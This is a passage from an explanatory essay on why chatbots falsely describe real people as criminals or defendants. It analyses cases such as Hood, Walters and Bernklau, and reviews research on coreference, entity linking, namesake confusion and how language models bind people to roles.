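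In March 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a complaint for Holmen under European data protection law, asking for deletion of the output, changes to the model and a fine. Smith's report doesn't cover whether ChatGPT had searched the web, and the complaint has no outcome that would help identify the cause.

ChatGPT also seems to have invented its claims about Mark Walters, an American radio host who promotes gun ownership. In 2023 a journalist asked it about a real lawsuit between the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, and Washington State's attorney general. ChatGPT answered that the foundation was suing Walters for fraud and embezzlement. He had never worked for the foundation and had no part in the case. Thorne suggests that the shared subject of gun rights tied Walters to the foundation in the training data. That could explain why his name came up, but not why ChatGPT said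 he was accused of fraud. Perhaps it did so because lawsuits by organizations against individuals are often about fraud.

ChatGPT had also told the journalist that it couldn't provide the information he wanted, so it probably wasn't reading the document. Walters sued OpenAI and lost, contrary to what Nieman Lab's article states. A Georgia court ruled for the company in 2025, partly because a reader in the journalist's position, who had seen several warnings, could not have taken the answer as fact.

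The table sorts the cases by the most likely fault and gives a rival explanation for each.

| Case | System | Web search | Likely fault | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hood | ChatGPT | Almost certainly not | Wrong role | Training text that misreported him |
| Bernklau | Copilot | Possibly | Wrong role | Misread search results |
| Keene (alleged) | Google AI Overviews | Yes | Wrong role | Misread search results, or another man's record |
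| Aachen doctor | Google AI Mode | Yes | Wrong person | Search results that put the two men side by side |
| Munich publishers | Google AI Overviews | Yes | Misread search results | A link between the firms in the weights |
| Holmen | ChatGPT | Unknown | Invention | A real murderer's story under the wrong name |
| Walters | ChatGPT | Probably not | Invention | Another defendant's case under his name |

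### What a false answer leaves open

The rival explanations are hard to rule out because different failures can produce the same sentence. In Hood's case, which is the simplest, ChatGPT could have written that he went to prison for bribery for several reasons. The training text may have contained an article that wrongly listed him among the guilty. The weights may have held only a link between his name and the scandal, so the model gave him the role people most often have in bribery stories. The model may also have stored the right role but failed to retrieve it, or stored the roles backwards.

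Tests that change the relation or swap the roles could have narrowed this down. Nobody has published such tests of ChatGPT in Hood's case, and OpenAI has long since replaced the version his constituents used.

Web search adds another possible source of error. LG Berlin II (2026), a court decision about two AI search tools, describes them as drawing on both patterns learned in training and web pages retrieved for the question. They write a new answer each time, so the same question may get different answers. A false sentence could come from the model's weights, a retrieved page, or a bad combination of the two.

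We can't tell which from the links beside an answer. JetStream Security's *AI Advisory* describes a test that *The New York Times* commissioned from Oumi, an AI start-up. In February 2026, 56% of the *correct* answers in Google's AI Overviews were "ungrounded", meaning that the sources often failed to support them. If a correct answer can appear beside a page that doesn't support it, we can learn little from the Wikipedia link in Keene's case about where the life sentence came from. The link does make it less likely that Google simply repeated a false article.

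Questioning a system after the fact doesn't settle it either. The Aachen court reasoned that Google could easily have checked the statements by putting the doctor's objections to its own AI, which would have found the statements false. Even if the AI had answered that way, it would be weak evidence of what the model had represented before, because the objections would have contained the correct answer, and chatbots tend to agree with what they are told. The Munich record is a little more informative. Later Overviews expressly warned users not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm, so the system could tell them apart by then. But Google attributed the new text to a revision through machine learning, and the earlier system may have lacked that ability.

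Chance matters too, since chatbots usually pick each word partly at random. Suppose one model knows only that a whistleblower has something to do with a scandal, and calls her a criminal in half of its answers. Another has stored her role correctly and slips in one answer out of twenty. A single false answer is ten times as likely to come from the model that lacks the role. But if 100 people ask the better model, and their answers are independent, the chance that at least one of them gets the false version is

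1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%

A person who gets the wrong answer may call a newspaper, while the other 95 or so have nothing to report. News that a chatbot has made such a mistake is therefore almost equally likely under either model. Repeated errors are stronger evidence against a rare slip. Copilot's accusations returned after they had disappeared, and Keene alleges that the life sentence attributed to him appeared in two successive years. However, a search that keeps misreading the same page would explain these repetitions as well as a missing role would.

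### Why the cases give no error rate

Court cases can't give an error rate because they include only some of the wrong answers and none of the right ones. Nobody knows how many whistleblowers ChatGPT described correctly in the month when it got Hood wrong, or how many people it has described wrongly without their finding out. Omitting the correct answers makes the problem look worse than it is, while omitting the undiscovered errors makes it look smaller, and we can't tell from the lawsuits which effect is larger.

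Lawsuits also record only the mistakes that make someone look worse. A chatbot that said Tom Hask had exposed bribery at his firm would be swapping the same two roles as one that said Mara Quill had gone to prison, but Hask would have no reason to complain, and Quill might never hear of it.

Measuring an error rate requires counting every result, as the Oumi test did for 4,326 searches from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with known answers. AI Overviews were right 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026. The questions covered many kinds of facts, so these figures don't measure how often Google confuses an informant with a murderer. JetStream Security multiplies the test's error rate by Google's more than five trillion searches a year to estimate tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. That estimate assumes that people's ordinary searches are as hard as the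 test questions.

A comparable test of roles would choose people from court records before anyone had seen what a chatbot wrote about them. Researchers would ask the chatbot about each person several times, with web search on and off, and would also count it as an error if the chatbot described a culprit as a hero. The sample would have to be fairly large, because even if a chatbot got the roles of all 300 randomly chosen people right, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence.

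## Which person a name refers to

Google's AI Mode attributed another man's record to the doctor in the Aachen case, so better knowledge of who did what would not have helped him. The triple (Quill, reported, Hask) must have a particular person in each slot, and if two women are named Mara Quill, the name doesn't determine which of them reported Hask.

Databases use identifiers to keep track of which entity a name refers to. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) describes a database in which every entity has an ID, a label, a description and a set of aliases. Facts connect the IDs, so the facts about different entities labelled "Munich" stay separate. A language model receives only strings, so it has to infer from the surrounding text who each one refers to. "Mara Quill", "the engineer" and "she" may all refer to one person in an article,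 while "Quill" may refer to different people in two articles.

Researchers divide the problem of identifying who a name refers to into two tasks. Coreference resolution means finding the expressions in a text that refer to the same person, such as a name and a later "she". Entity linking means deciding which real individual that person is.

### Coreference and its shortcuts

The best-known test of coreference is the Winograd schema, a pair of sentences that differ by one word, which changes what a pronoun refers to. *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) gives the example "Ann asked Mary what time the library closes, because she had forgotten." People usually ask about things they don't know, so "she" is Ann. If "but" replaces "because", "she" is Mary, since "but" signals that Ann didn't get the answer she expected. Neither name has more to do with forgetting than the other.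 A system that merely connects asking with forgetting would pick Ann both times and get only the first sentence right.

Other schemas are less well built. In "The lions ate the zebras because they are predators", a system can choose the lions without working out who ate whom, because "predators" is more often associated with "lions" than with "zebras". The original Winograd Schema Challenge had 273 examples, and *Back to Square One* (2021) reports that a later analysis classed 37 of them as associative. By 2019, language models scored about 90% on a variant of the challenge, and Sakaguchi and colleagues wanted to know how much of that success came from reasoning.

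They paid crowdworkers to write new pairs and had other workers reject any that word association alone could answer. That left 53,000 problems. An algorithm called AfLite then looked for shortcuts that people had missed:

1. Fine-tune RoBERTa, a language model of the time, on 6,000 of the problems, and use it to turn each of the remaining 47,000 into a vector.
2. Train 64 simple linear classifiers to predict the answers from the vectors, each on a different random 10,000 problems.
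3. For each problem, calculate how often the classifiers that had not trained on it got it right.
4. Remove the 500 most predictable problems, provided the classifiers were right at least 75% of the time, and repeat until fewer than 500 qualify.

AfLite removed, for example, a pair of sentences in which William can climb only beginner walls while Jason climbs advanced ones, with one sentence ending "because he is very weak" and the other "because he is very strong." No single word reveals the answer, but a system can match the unflattering adjective to the unflattering half of the sentence. Filtering by pointwise mutual information left most of these patterns in place.

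Only 12,282 problems remained after filtering. People answered 94% correctly, and the best models between 59.4% and 79.1%, depending on how much training data they had. The gap is a little hard to interpret because AfLite used vectors from a fine-tuned RoBERTa model, so it may also have removed some problems that RoBERTa had solved legitimately. AfLite also missed some shortcuts. According to *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), word correlation still solves many WinoGrande sentences, and the filter often removed only one sentence of a pair. When only one remains, a system can again answer it correctly by always making the same association.

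A similar problem occurs naturally in biographical text. In *Mind the GAP*, Webster, Recasens and colleagues (2018) collected 8,908 pronoun–name pairs from Wikipedia passages that contain two people of the same gender and a pronoun that might refer to either. One passage names McFerran's horse farm, then mentions that after "his" death John E. Green acquired it. A reader infers that "his" refers to McFerran because farms change hands when their owners die. Webster and colleagues balanced the collection so that each name was right equally often, and always picking the first name would therefore work no better than always picking the second. Four existing systems had overall F1 scores between 50.5 and 64.7 out of 100, where F1 combines the share of a system's links that are right with the share of the right links that it finds. All four did worse on feminine pronouns, which made up less than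 20% of the gendered pronouns in their training data.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, isolated one association behind such errors, between gender and occupation. Their dataset, WinoBias, has 3,160 sentences about people in 40 occupations. In one sentence, a salesperson sells books to a librarian because "she" was trying to sell them. "She" must mean the salesperson, but the stereotype favors the librarian, since 84% of American librarians were women. Three systems scored an average of 21.1 points lower when the correct answer went against the stereotype than when it matched.

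On sentences that require knowledge of the situation, the strongest system Zhao and colleagues tested scored 74.9 when the correct answer matched the stereotype and 47.7 when it contradicted it. They then retrained the system with gender-swapped examples, placeholders instead of names, and word vectors adjusted to carry less gender information. The scores became 62.4 and 60.3, while the average stayed at 61.3. The association had therefore improved accuracy on sentences where the stereotype was true and reduced it on the others, with no overall gain in finding the right person. A separate paper with the same main title, *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (2018), found that the bias for particular occupations correlated with both employment figures and gender statistics in text.

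Current chatbots are far more capable than the systems in these tests, and a sentence about two women and a library is no longer much of a test for a leading model. A high score on the published sets would also be weak evidence of ability, since the sentences and their answers have been online for years and may be in the training data. But a model that succeeds on one version of a sentence may still fail on another. *WinoPron* (2024) revised an older set of schemas and found that most of the models it tested were not robust to a change of pronoun. The models had more trouble with rarer sets of pronouns, and more trouble with forms such as "him" than with "he".

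### Entity linking and the weight of fame

Once a system knows that "Hask" and "he" are the same man, it still has to decide which Hask he is. A standard entity linker first finds the names in a text (mention detection), then draws up a list of people each name could refer to (candidate generation), and finally chooses between them (disambiguation). Provatorova, Vakulenko and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness Evaluation of Entity Disambiguation Using Prior Probes*, explain that the last step typically uses two quantities. One is the prior, the probability of encountering a candidate whatever the document is about. The other is how well the candidate fits the context. A simple way to combine them is

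score(person) = log P(person | name) + w × log P(context | person)

where w is the weight on the context. With w = 1 this is Bayes' rule, apart from a constant that is the same for every candidate.

Suppose Tom Hask, the director who paid the bribes, shares his name with a famous footballer. The footballer accounts for 98% of mentions of "Tom Hask" and the director for 2%, so the prior odds are 49 to 1 in favour of the footballer. An article then says that Hask told the auditors the payments were consultancy fees, a statement 200 times as likely in a text about the director as in one about the footballer. At full weight, this context makes the odds 200 to 49 in favour of the director, a probability of about 80%. A linker that gives the context half its proper weight multiplies the director's odds by only √200, or about 14. The director's probability is then 22%, so the linker chooses the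 footballer.

Relying on a prior isn't a mistake in itself. If the evidence in the sentence favored the director by only 20 to 1, the footballer would still be the better guess, by 49 to 20, even with that evidence given full weight. The guess would be right more often than not. The defect is to keep choosing the famous person when the text is clear enough for a human reader to tell who is meant.

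Provatorova and colleagues built the ShadowLink dataset to look for this defect, which they call entity overshadowing, in which a common entity hides a rarer one with the same name. For each of 904 ambiguous names, they took the most common entity and a less common one, with short snippets from web pages that mention them. The entities include things as well as people. The researchers also wrote neutral sentences, such as one in which something "reminded me of" the name, to find out which entity a linker picks by default.

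The best of eight linkers had an F1 score of 0.35 on the rarer entities. REL, one of the newest at the time, scored 0.54 on the common entities and 0.21 on the rarer ones. It scored 0.91 on obscure entities whose names were mostly unambiguous, so obscurity alone doesn't explain its low score on the rarer ones. In 50.9% of its answers about the rarer entities, REL gave the same wrong candidate that it gave for the neutral sentences. Two human annotators scored about 0.95 on both common and rarer entities, excluding the 15% of snippets that at least one of them found ambiguous.

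The same thing happens when a system searches for documents. Chen, Gudipati and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP*, made "AmbER sets", groups of questions about entities that share a name. One question is which instrument Abe Lincoln plays. It refers to a musician who plays the trombone, but one system ranked the page about the president first. Every question contains enough information to identify the right entity. One collection of 2,093 sets covers only people. The most famous person in each set is the one with the most Wikipedia page views. The table shows how four retrieval systems performed on the question-answering part of this collection.

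| Retriever | Right page first, most famous person | Right page first, lesser-known namesakes | Namesake's page ranked above the right one, most famous person | Namesake's page ranked above the right one, lesser-known namesakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 28.2% | 7.3% | 27.9% | 76.1% |
| DPR | 19.6% | 7.9% | 2.6% | 27.0% |
| BLINK | 40.5% | 24.6% | 4.4% | 27.6% |
| Bootleg | 77.1% | 59.1% | 3.7% | 28.7% |

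TF-IDF only matches words, giving rare ones more weight, so its bias can't come from a neural network's training. Chen and colleagues suggest that famous people have longer pages, where the question's words may appear more often. The bias mostly disappeared when a system had the right page. On a task that involves filling in a missing fact, a model scored 85.0 for famous people and 83.5 for their namesakes when given the correct page, but 38.2 and 32.6 when it had to rely on retrieved pages.

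These retrievers are five years old, and a current search engine should find the trombonist. But a chatbot with web search still depends on a ranking of pages, and if a person's namesake dominates that ranking, the model may be given pages about the wrong person.

### Namesakes inside a language model

Any choice a language model makes between namesakes has to happen in its activations, because it has no list of candidates and doesn't output a link. In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) examined the activations of five models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, at the last token of each name. They measured whether mentions of the same entity were close together and far from mentions of other entities. For ambiguous names in Llama-2 7B, a summary score of this grouping, between 0 and 1, rose from 0.38 at the input to 0.87 at layer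 8. Mentions of Georgia the country and Georgia the American state overlapped at the input but were clearly separate by that layer.

So even small, older models can tell entities with the same name apart, given enough context. But the method made the task easier. Sakata and colleagues fed each sentence in twice and took the activation from the second copy, so the model had already seen the whole sentence when it reached the name. A model that reads "Hask" as the first word of an article doesn't have that context. The researchers also compressed the activations with a technique that uses the correct labels, and their data weren't limited to people.

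A model that can tell two entities apart may still choose the wrong one. *To Know or Not To Know?* (2024) tested models on names that could refer either to a company or to something else, such as a fruit or a person. The models had already shown that they knew both meanings of every name, but they used the correct one only 85.3% of the time on average, with a clear bias towards their preferred meaning. For names shared by a person and a company, all the models preferred the company.

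*When Names Cross Scripts* (2026) comes closer to the case of two people with one name. It tests whether models can tell if two records from the medieval Mongol world concern the same person. On five pairs of records in which different people had identical names, all five models failed every time when they had only the names, mostly by treating two people as one. The names alone were not enough to separate them, although a careful model would have declined to answer. With evidence from the sources, such as dates, relatives or political setting, accuracy was at least 87% on 98 cross-language items. Five pairs are very few, but the result fits the earlier ones. Current models can separate namesakes when they have enough detail, but will often merge them otherwise.

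### Merging two people or choosing the famous one

When two people share a name, a model can replace the obscure person with the famous one or combine facts about both into a person who never existed. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, provide the most direct evidence on which of these happens. They took 500 ambiguous names from Wikipedia, each shared by 4.6 people on average, and asked five models for a biography based on five retrieved passages. Llama-2 13B wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970, combining a swimmer's birth date with an American football figure's date of death.

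A fact-checker who takes each claim separately would find nothing wrong with this biography, because each claim is true of some Dick Hanley. Chiang and Lee therefore grouped the claims that a reader would assume were about one person, matched each group to a single Wikipedia page, and checked all the claims in the group against that page. Llama's accuracy fell from 94.8% to 78.4% under this stricter rule, and ChatGPT's from 98.3% to 92.1%. Llama's texts read like a biography of one person but drew on 1.7 people on average. ChatGPT's texts described 2.2 people on average and drew on 2.3, so readers could usually tell that there was more than one.

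Fame had surprisingly little effect on which person a model chose. When a model wrote about only one of several people in the passages it was given, it chose the one with the most page views just 45% to 55% of the time. So when the prompt included documents, the main error was merging different people into one, at least among the weaker models of 2024.

It is less clear what happens when a model answers from its weights. The most relevant work concerns a phenomenon with a similar name, knowledge overshadowing. In *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024; a different team from the Zhang, Li and Wu who invented Andoria) studied questions with several conditions, one of which the model ignores. When asked for outstanding female AI scientists, the open model OLMo included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. The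 team counted 431 mentions of male AI scientists in OLMo's training data and none of female ones.

They then fine-tuned models on invented facts in which one kind of answer was far more common than another. Their measure was the relative hallucination rate:

R = (how often the common answer appears where the rare one is right) / (how often it appears where it is right itself)

For questions about when an event happened, Llama-2 7B's R rose from 45.7% when the common kind was ten times as frequent to 70.5% when it was a hundred times as frequent. A follow-up, *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), found that R rises linearly with the logarithm of this ratio. R also rises when the distinguishing words make up a smaller part of the question, and it was higher in larger models. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, so the trend with model size may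 not extend to today's models.

A shared name could work in the same way. In "Where was Tom Hask, the director, born?", most of the words also fit a footballer of the same name, and only "director" excludes him. If the law carries over to namesakes, the model should give the footballer's birthplace more often the more famous he is, and less often the longer the description of the director is. This is an extrapolation, since neither study tested namesakes, and similar names may also interfere with each other during training.

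Other evidence on fame is mixed. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found that 22 models tended to choose well-known wrong answers in multiple-choice tests. One chose Marguerite of Valois over the less famous Marie de' Medici, who married the same French king. But *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) found that models choosing between two scientists made fewer errors when the wrong one was more famous. For a GPT model at its high setting, the error rate fell from 13.5% to 8.2%. Perhaps models have learned enough about famous scientists to rule them out. The people in these questions had different names, though, and a model can't use information about the footballer to rule him out if it doesn't distinguish between the two Hasks.

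Famous namesakes can distort a model's answer when the model recalls them. *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (2026) guesses a person's nationality by having a model recall famous people with the same name. The method misidentified Guillermo Cerda, a Mexican, as Chilean, one of several errors in which better-known namesakes came from another country. Because the method asks for famous namesakes, it doesn't show how often a model would recall them unprompted.

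A third cause is that the wrong person appears first. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents, models that can take actions, on a retailer's customer records. When two customers matched a search and the wrong one came first, many agents changed that customer's account and disclosed private data from it. Showing the agents every match reduced both errors. Some developers have their tools check for ambiguous names. *mimeo* (2026), a tool that collects an expert's public work, does this with a web search and a model call. If the name is ambiguous, the user has to choose a person before the tool continues.

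How a system handles a shared name depends on where its information comes from. Search systems tend to favor the famous person, and models that receive documents about several people with the same name tend to merge them. The evidence is mostly indirect for models answering from memory about two people with the same name, which is the situation closest to an ordinary chatbot without search.

### Whether role errors are really identity errors

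This suggests a simpler explanation for the cases in which a chatbot accused an innocent person. The model may correctly represent who reported the bribes and who paid them, but attach the whistleblower's name to the wrong person. If so, there is no separate problem with roles, and better entity linking would fix these errors.

One difficulty with explaining these errors as mistaken identity is that a model that simply confuses two people should attribute one person's record to the other. That happened to the Aachen doctor but not to Brian Hood, whose employer and scandal ChatGPT got right.

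If the identity account allows partial mergers, it can explain every role error without predicting any. A defender of the account can say that mergers are often partial, as in the biography of Dick Hanley, and that ChatGPT merged Hood with one of the guilty men but kept most of Hood's details. But we can describe any exchange of roles this way. If Mara Quill receives Hask's guilty plea, we can call the result a merger of Quill and Hask.

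If merging two people affects more than the event itself, a model that confuses Quill with Hask should sometimes give her his birthplace or call him the cellist. A model that has only their roles wrong should get these other facts right. Researchers could also add details that identify Quill without revealing what she did, such as her profession and year of birth. This should make the errors rarer if the model confused her with Hask, but they should persist if it stored the wrong role. Nobody seems to have run either test on the publicized cases.

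The AmbER results offer a partial substitute, because in one condition the model is given the right person's page. The model that filled in missing facts still scored only about 84 out of 100 in that condition. Errors clearly remain even when a system has the right person, though strict marking may account for some of the lost points, and the facts were mostly about instruments, sports and military service, not about who did what to whom.

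These errors can also be serious. Copilot gave the reporter Martin Bernklau's real address but described him as a defendant. An entity linker that correctly distinguished Bernklau from everyone else with his name would not have prevented this, even though the error could be called a merger of the reporter and the defendant.

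## Reading who did what to whom from a sentence

A system that has identified everyone in an article still has to work out what each of them did. If Copilot had the court reports Martin Bernklau wrote in its context when it called him a defendant, it identified the right man but misread his role in the trials.

Linguists call the parts that people play in an event, such as agent and patient, thematic roles. These roles don't always line up with the grammatical subject and object. The tiger is the subject of both "the tiger punched the panther" and "the tiger was punched by the panther", but it is the agent in the first and the patient in the second. To find the agent, a reader has to combine the order of the nouns with the form of the verb.

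Readers can often tell who did what to whom without using grammar. In "the ball was kicked by the boy", only the boy could have kicked, and anyone who knows that judges sentence defendants can guess most of the roles in a court report. A test of whether a reader can get roles from grammar therefore needs reversible sentences, in which either person could plausibly have been the agent.

### The lawyer and the author

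Denning and colleagues wrote 94 reversible sentences, one of them "the lawyer saved the author", and made four variants of each.

| Variant | Roles | Construction | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author was saved by the lawyer | Same | Passive | Same |
| The author saved the lawyer | Swapped | Active | Same |
| The attorney rescued the writer | Same | Active | Near-synonyms |
| The attorney was rescued by the writer | Swapped | Passive | Near-synonyms |

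They fed the sentences to BERT and GPT-2 Small, which have little more than 100 million parameters each, and to Llama 2 and Persimmon, which have 7 and 8 billion. None of the four had any training beyond predicting words, because the researchers wanted to know whether that is enough to learn roles. For each sentence, they recorded the activations at one token that can draw on the whole sentence, such as the full stop, and compared sentences by cosine similarity:

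cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If the activations mainly reflected meaning, those for "the lawyer saved the author" would be closer to those for its passive, "the author was saved by the lawyer", than to those for "the author saved the lawyer".

In all four models, the sentence with the roles swapped was closer to the original than the passive was, and this held across layers. The pattern was least consistent in Llama 2, where the 95% confidence interval for the share of sentences that follow it runs from 77% to 91%. When 117 people scored the same kinds of pairs from 1 to 100, they rated the passive as closer to the original. To them, swapping the roles changed a sentence about as much as changing the roles, the construction and the words together.

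### Whether similarity is the right measure

Grammar evidently shaped these activations more than roles did, but the models may still have had the roles. Suppose a model described each sentence with three numbers: 5 for the words, 3 or −3 for active or passive, and 1 or −1 for which person is the agent. The original would be (5, 3, 1), its passive (5, −3, 1) and the swapped sentence (5, 3, −1). The cosine similarities would then be

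original and passive: 17/35 ≈ 0.49

original and swapped: 33/35 ≈ 0.94

The swapped sentence looks nearly identical to the original, but the third number always identifies the agent, and a later layer could use only that number.

In a second experiment, Denning and colleagues looked for such a signal by training classifiers to tell from the activations whether two sentences gave the nouns the same roles or opposite ones. With the lawyer sentences, a classifier could succeed without detecting roles, because the roles are the same if the nouns come in opposite orders and only one sentence contains "by". They therefore wrote 1,200 new sentences in 12 constructions, from "the man gave the woman the milk" to "it was the woman who the milk was given to by the man". They trained each classifier on ten constructions and tested it on the other two.

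Accuracy was mostly below 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Classifiers using the best layer, which was in GPT-2, were 99.5% accurate on one pair of constructions but only 32% accurate on another, so they had probably learned quirks of particular constructions. These sentences are hard for people too. When the constructions differed in one or two respects, about 70% of raters judged a pair with matching roles more similar than a pair with opposite roles.

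The attention heads gave a different result. A classifier that used only how strongly one BERT head connected the content words reached 79%. In that head, the verb attended more to the agent than to the patient in most constructions, whichever was the subject. The analysis needed a model that attends in both directions, so it covered only BERT, and it didn't test whether the head affects BERT's predictions. But the head could hardly favor the agent across so many constructions unless BERT represents, in some form, who the agent is.

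Denning and colleagues acknowledge that their classifiers were simple and mostly read a single token. A model answering a question about a sentence can attend to any earlier token, so it may get the role from the verb or one of the names, and the full stop doesn't have to encode it.

Other probes have found more. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, trained four very small models on Wikipedia text, froze their layers, and trained a simple readout to find the words that answer questions such as "Who took a walk?" The readout's F1 score was between 36 and 45, depending on the size of the model, against 24 to 26 for the same readout on an untrained network. Training the whole model for the task raised the score to between 45 and 66. Pre-training had therefore taught the models something about roles, though far from everything. However,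 the sentences came from ordinary text, and many of them, such as "the dog took a long walk", would not make sense with the roles swapped.

Probes can also find information that a model doesn't use. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of a series of characters. While the model processed the sentences about one character, a probe could read both that character's trait and the previous character's from its activations. The researchers then patched activations in lists such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." Changing the activations at Alice's tokens changed the model's answer about who was tall. Changing the copy of her trait at Bob's tokens had no effect on that answer, although the model did use information stored there to work out who came after Alice.

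The alternative is to ask the model who did what. Denning and colleagues avoided this because a wrong answer may mean only that the model misunderstood the question, and a right one may come from a shallow trick. But reversible sentences rule out many of these tricks, and when a chatbot misdescribes someone, the answer harms that person regardless of what the model's activations contain.

Bogdan and Lindsey had models read "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks" and then complete a sentence such as "Bob is the one who prepares". Qwen3-32B barely beat guessing. Much larger open models, including DeepSeek-R1, were often wrong, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly succeeded. When each person had a separate sentence, as in "Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food", most models were almost perfect. The weaker models therefore had trouble with the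 compressed grammar, in which a single word, "food", is the object of two people's actions.

### How a model keeps two people apart

To answer such questions, a model has to bind each person to the right action or attribute. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied short texts in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. A model that kept only a bag of words would have two people and two countries and no way to pair them. They found that models pair them with tags, which they call binding IDs:

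1. At "Alice", the model adds a vector to the residual stream that marks the first pair. At "Bob", it adds one that marks the second.
2. It adds a matching vector at "France" and another at "Thailand".
3. When a question mentions Bob, the model retrieves the country whose tag matches his, and from it the city, Bangkok.

The tag depends on the pair's number, k, and not on who the person is or which country it is:

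activation at a name = f(name) + b(k)

activation at a country = g(country) + c(k)

The results of causal interventions matched two predictions of this account. If the activation at "France" contains only the country and its tag, then replacing it with the activation of the first country in another text should make the model place Alice in that country and leave Bob where he was, and it did. If the model matches tags and ignores positions, then making the two countries' activations appear to have swapped positions in the text should have little effect, which was also the case.

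The most direct test changed the tags. Feng and Steinhardt estimated b(1) − b(0) by subtracting the activation at the first name from the activation at the second and averaging over 500 samples. They added this vector at "Alice" and subtracted it at "Bob", which should swap the tags and make the model answer "Bangkok" for Alice. They did the same for the countries. The table shows how often LLaMA 30B still gave the answer the text supports.

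| Tags exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| On the countries | 0% | 3% |
| On the names | 0% | 1% |
| On both | 97% | 99% |

Swapping both sets restored the right answers because the tags matched again. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. Few results in this field are as clear. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) still uses a version of this test, applied to the person the question is about.

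The tags are also fairly general. In texts with three people, Feng and Steinhardt erased the tags and put in tags from texts about colored shapes, a different task. This brought accuracy to 71%, compared with 88% for the task's own tags and 33% for guessing. The method worked better in larger models, but models also use other methods. In a multiple-choice task, a model attached each option to its letter without a separate tag.

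### Two people in the same event

A tag shared by two items pairs them but doesn't specify the role of each. Pairing Alice with France is enough to represent that she lives there, because a country can't live in a person. In "Quill reported Hask", however, either person could have reported the other. A shared tag would link both names to the reporting without encoding who reported whom.

*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) found a richer form of binding in texts that give several facts about each person, for example that Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. In the middle layers of Llama 3 8B, the activation at "Berlin" encodes both which person the city belongs to and which relation connects them. Plotted along two directions, the cities' activations form a rough grid, with people along one side and relations along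 the other. When the researchers moved a city's activation across the grid, the model favored that city as an answer only while the activation stayed in or near its own cell. Disturbing the activations along these two directions reduced accuracy, while disturbing them along random directions had little effect.

So the binding includes the relation, which brings it close to a relational fact. It also seems to resist stereotypes. In an example from earlier work on propositional probes, the text implies that a CEO is female and a nurse is male. Reading the grid identified the right person 94% of the time in texts that went against the stereotype like this, and 95% of the time in texts that matched it. In a similar comparison, the coreference systems that Zhao and colleagues tested in 2018 scored 21 points lower on texts that went against the stereotype, though those scores came from the systems'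 answers rather than a readout of the activations.

The grid still leaves out the hardest case. The second item in these facts is usually a city or an occupation, not another person, and Dai and colleagues leave open what happens when someone moves from one end of a relation to the other, as both people do when an article reads "Quill reported Hask" and then "Hask sued Quill." The best models evidently handle such sentences, but neither binding IDs nor the grid explains how.

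### When an article names many people

Reports of a large trial may name a dozen defendants, witnesses and lawyers, but Feng and Steinhardt used only two or three pairs. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested up to 20 pairs and found that position in the list alone no longer explained the models' answers. They identified three ways a model retrieves an item from the list.

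To separate the routes, the researchers ran a model on two texts. The first says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. The second says that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asks what Ann loves. They copied the activation at the last token of the second question into the run on the first text, just before the model retrieves its answer. Each route then leads to a different item in the first text.

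| Route | What the copied activation refers to | Resulting answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second pair in the list | Jam |
| Lexical | The pair that contains Ann | Ale |
| Reflexive | The word "pie" itself | Pie |
| None of these | Nothing the model uses | Tea |

A model that reads from left to right needs the reflexive route. At "Tim" in "Tim loves tea", the model hasn't reached "tea" yet, so it can't mark the name with the drink. To answer "Who loves tea?", it carries a pointer to "Tim" forward to "tea" and later follows the pointer back. The same problem arises when the text says "Quill reported Hask" and the question is "Who reported Hask?"

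The pattern was similar in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. With 20 pairs, the positional route decided nearly every answer when it pointed to the start or end of the list, but only about 20% when it pointed to the middle. Many of the other answers there were items close to the one it pointed to. In the two models tested with every list length from 3 to 20, the route became weaker in the middle as the list grew. The researchers summarized the three routes in a formula for the score of item i:

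score(i) = w_pos × N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex × [i = i_L] + w_ref × [i = i_R]

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the items that the positional, lexical and reflexive routes point to, and each w is a route's weight. N is a bell curve that spreads part of the score over neighboring items, and each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. For Gemma 2 2B, the formula's predictions averaged 0.95 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the model's probabilities. A version using only position, with no spread, scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating all 20 items as equally likely.

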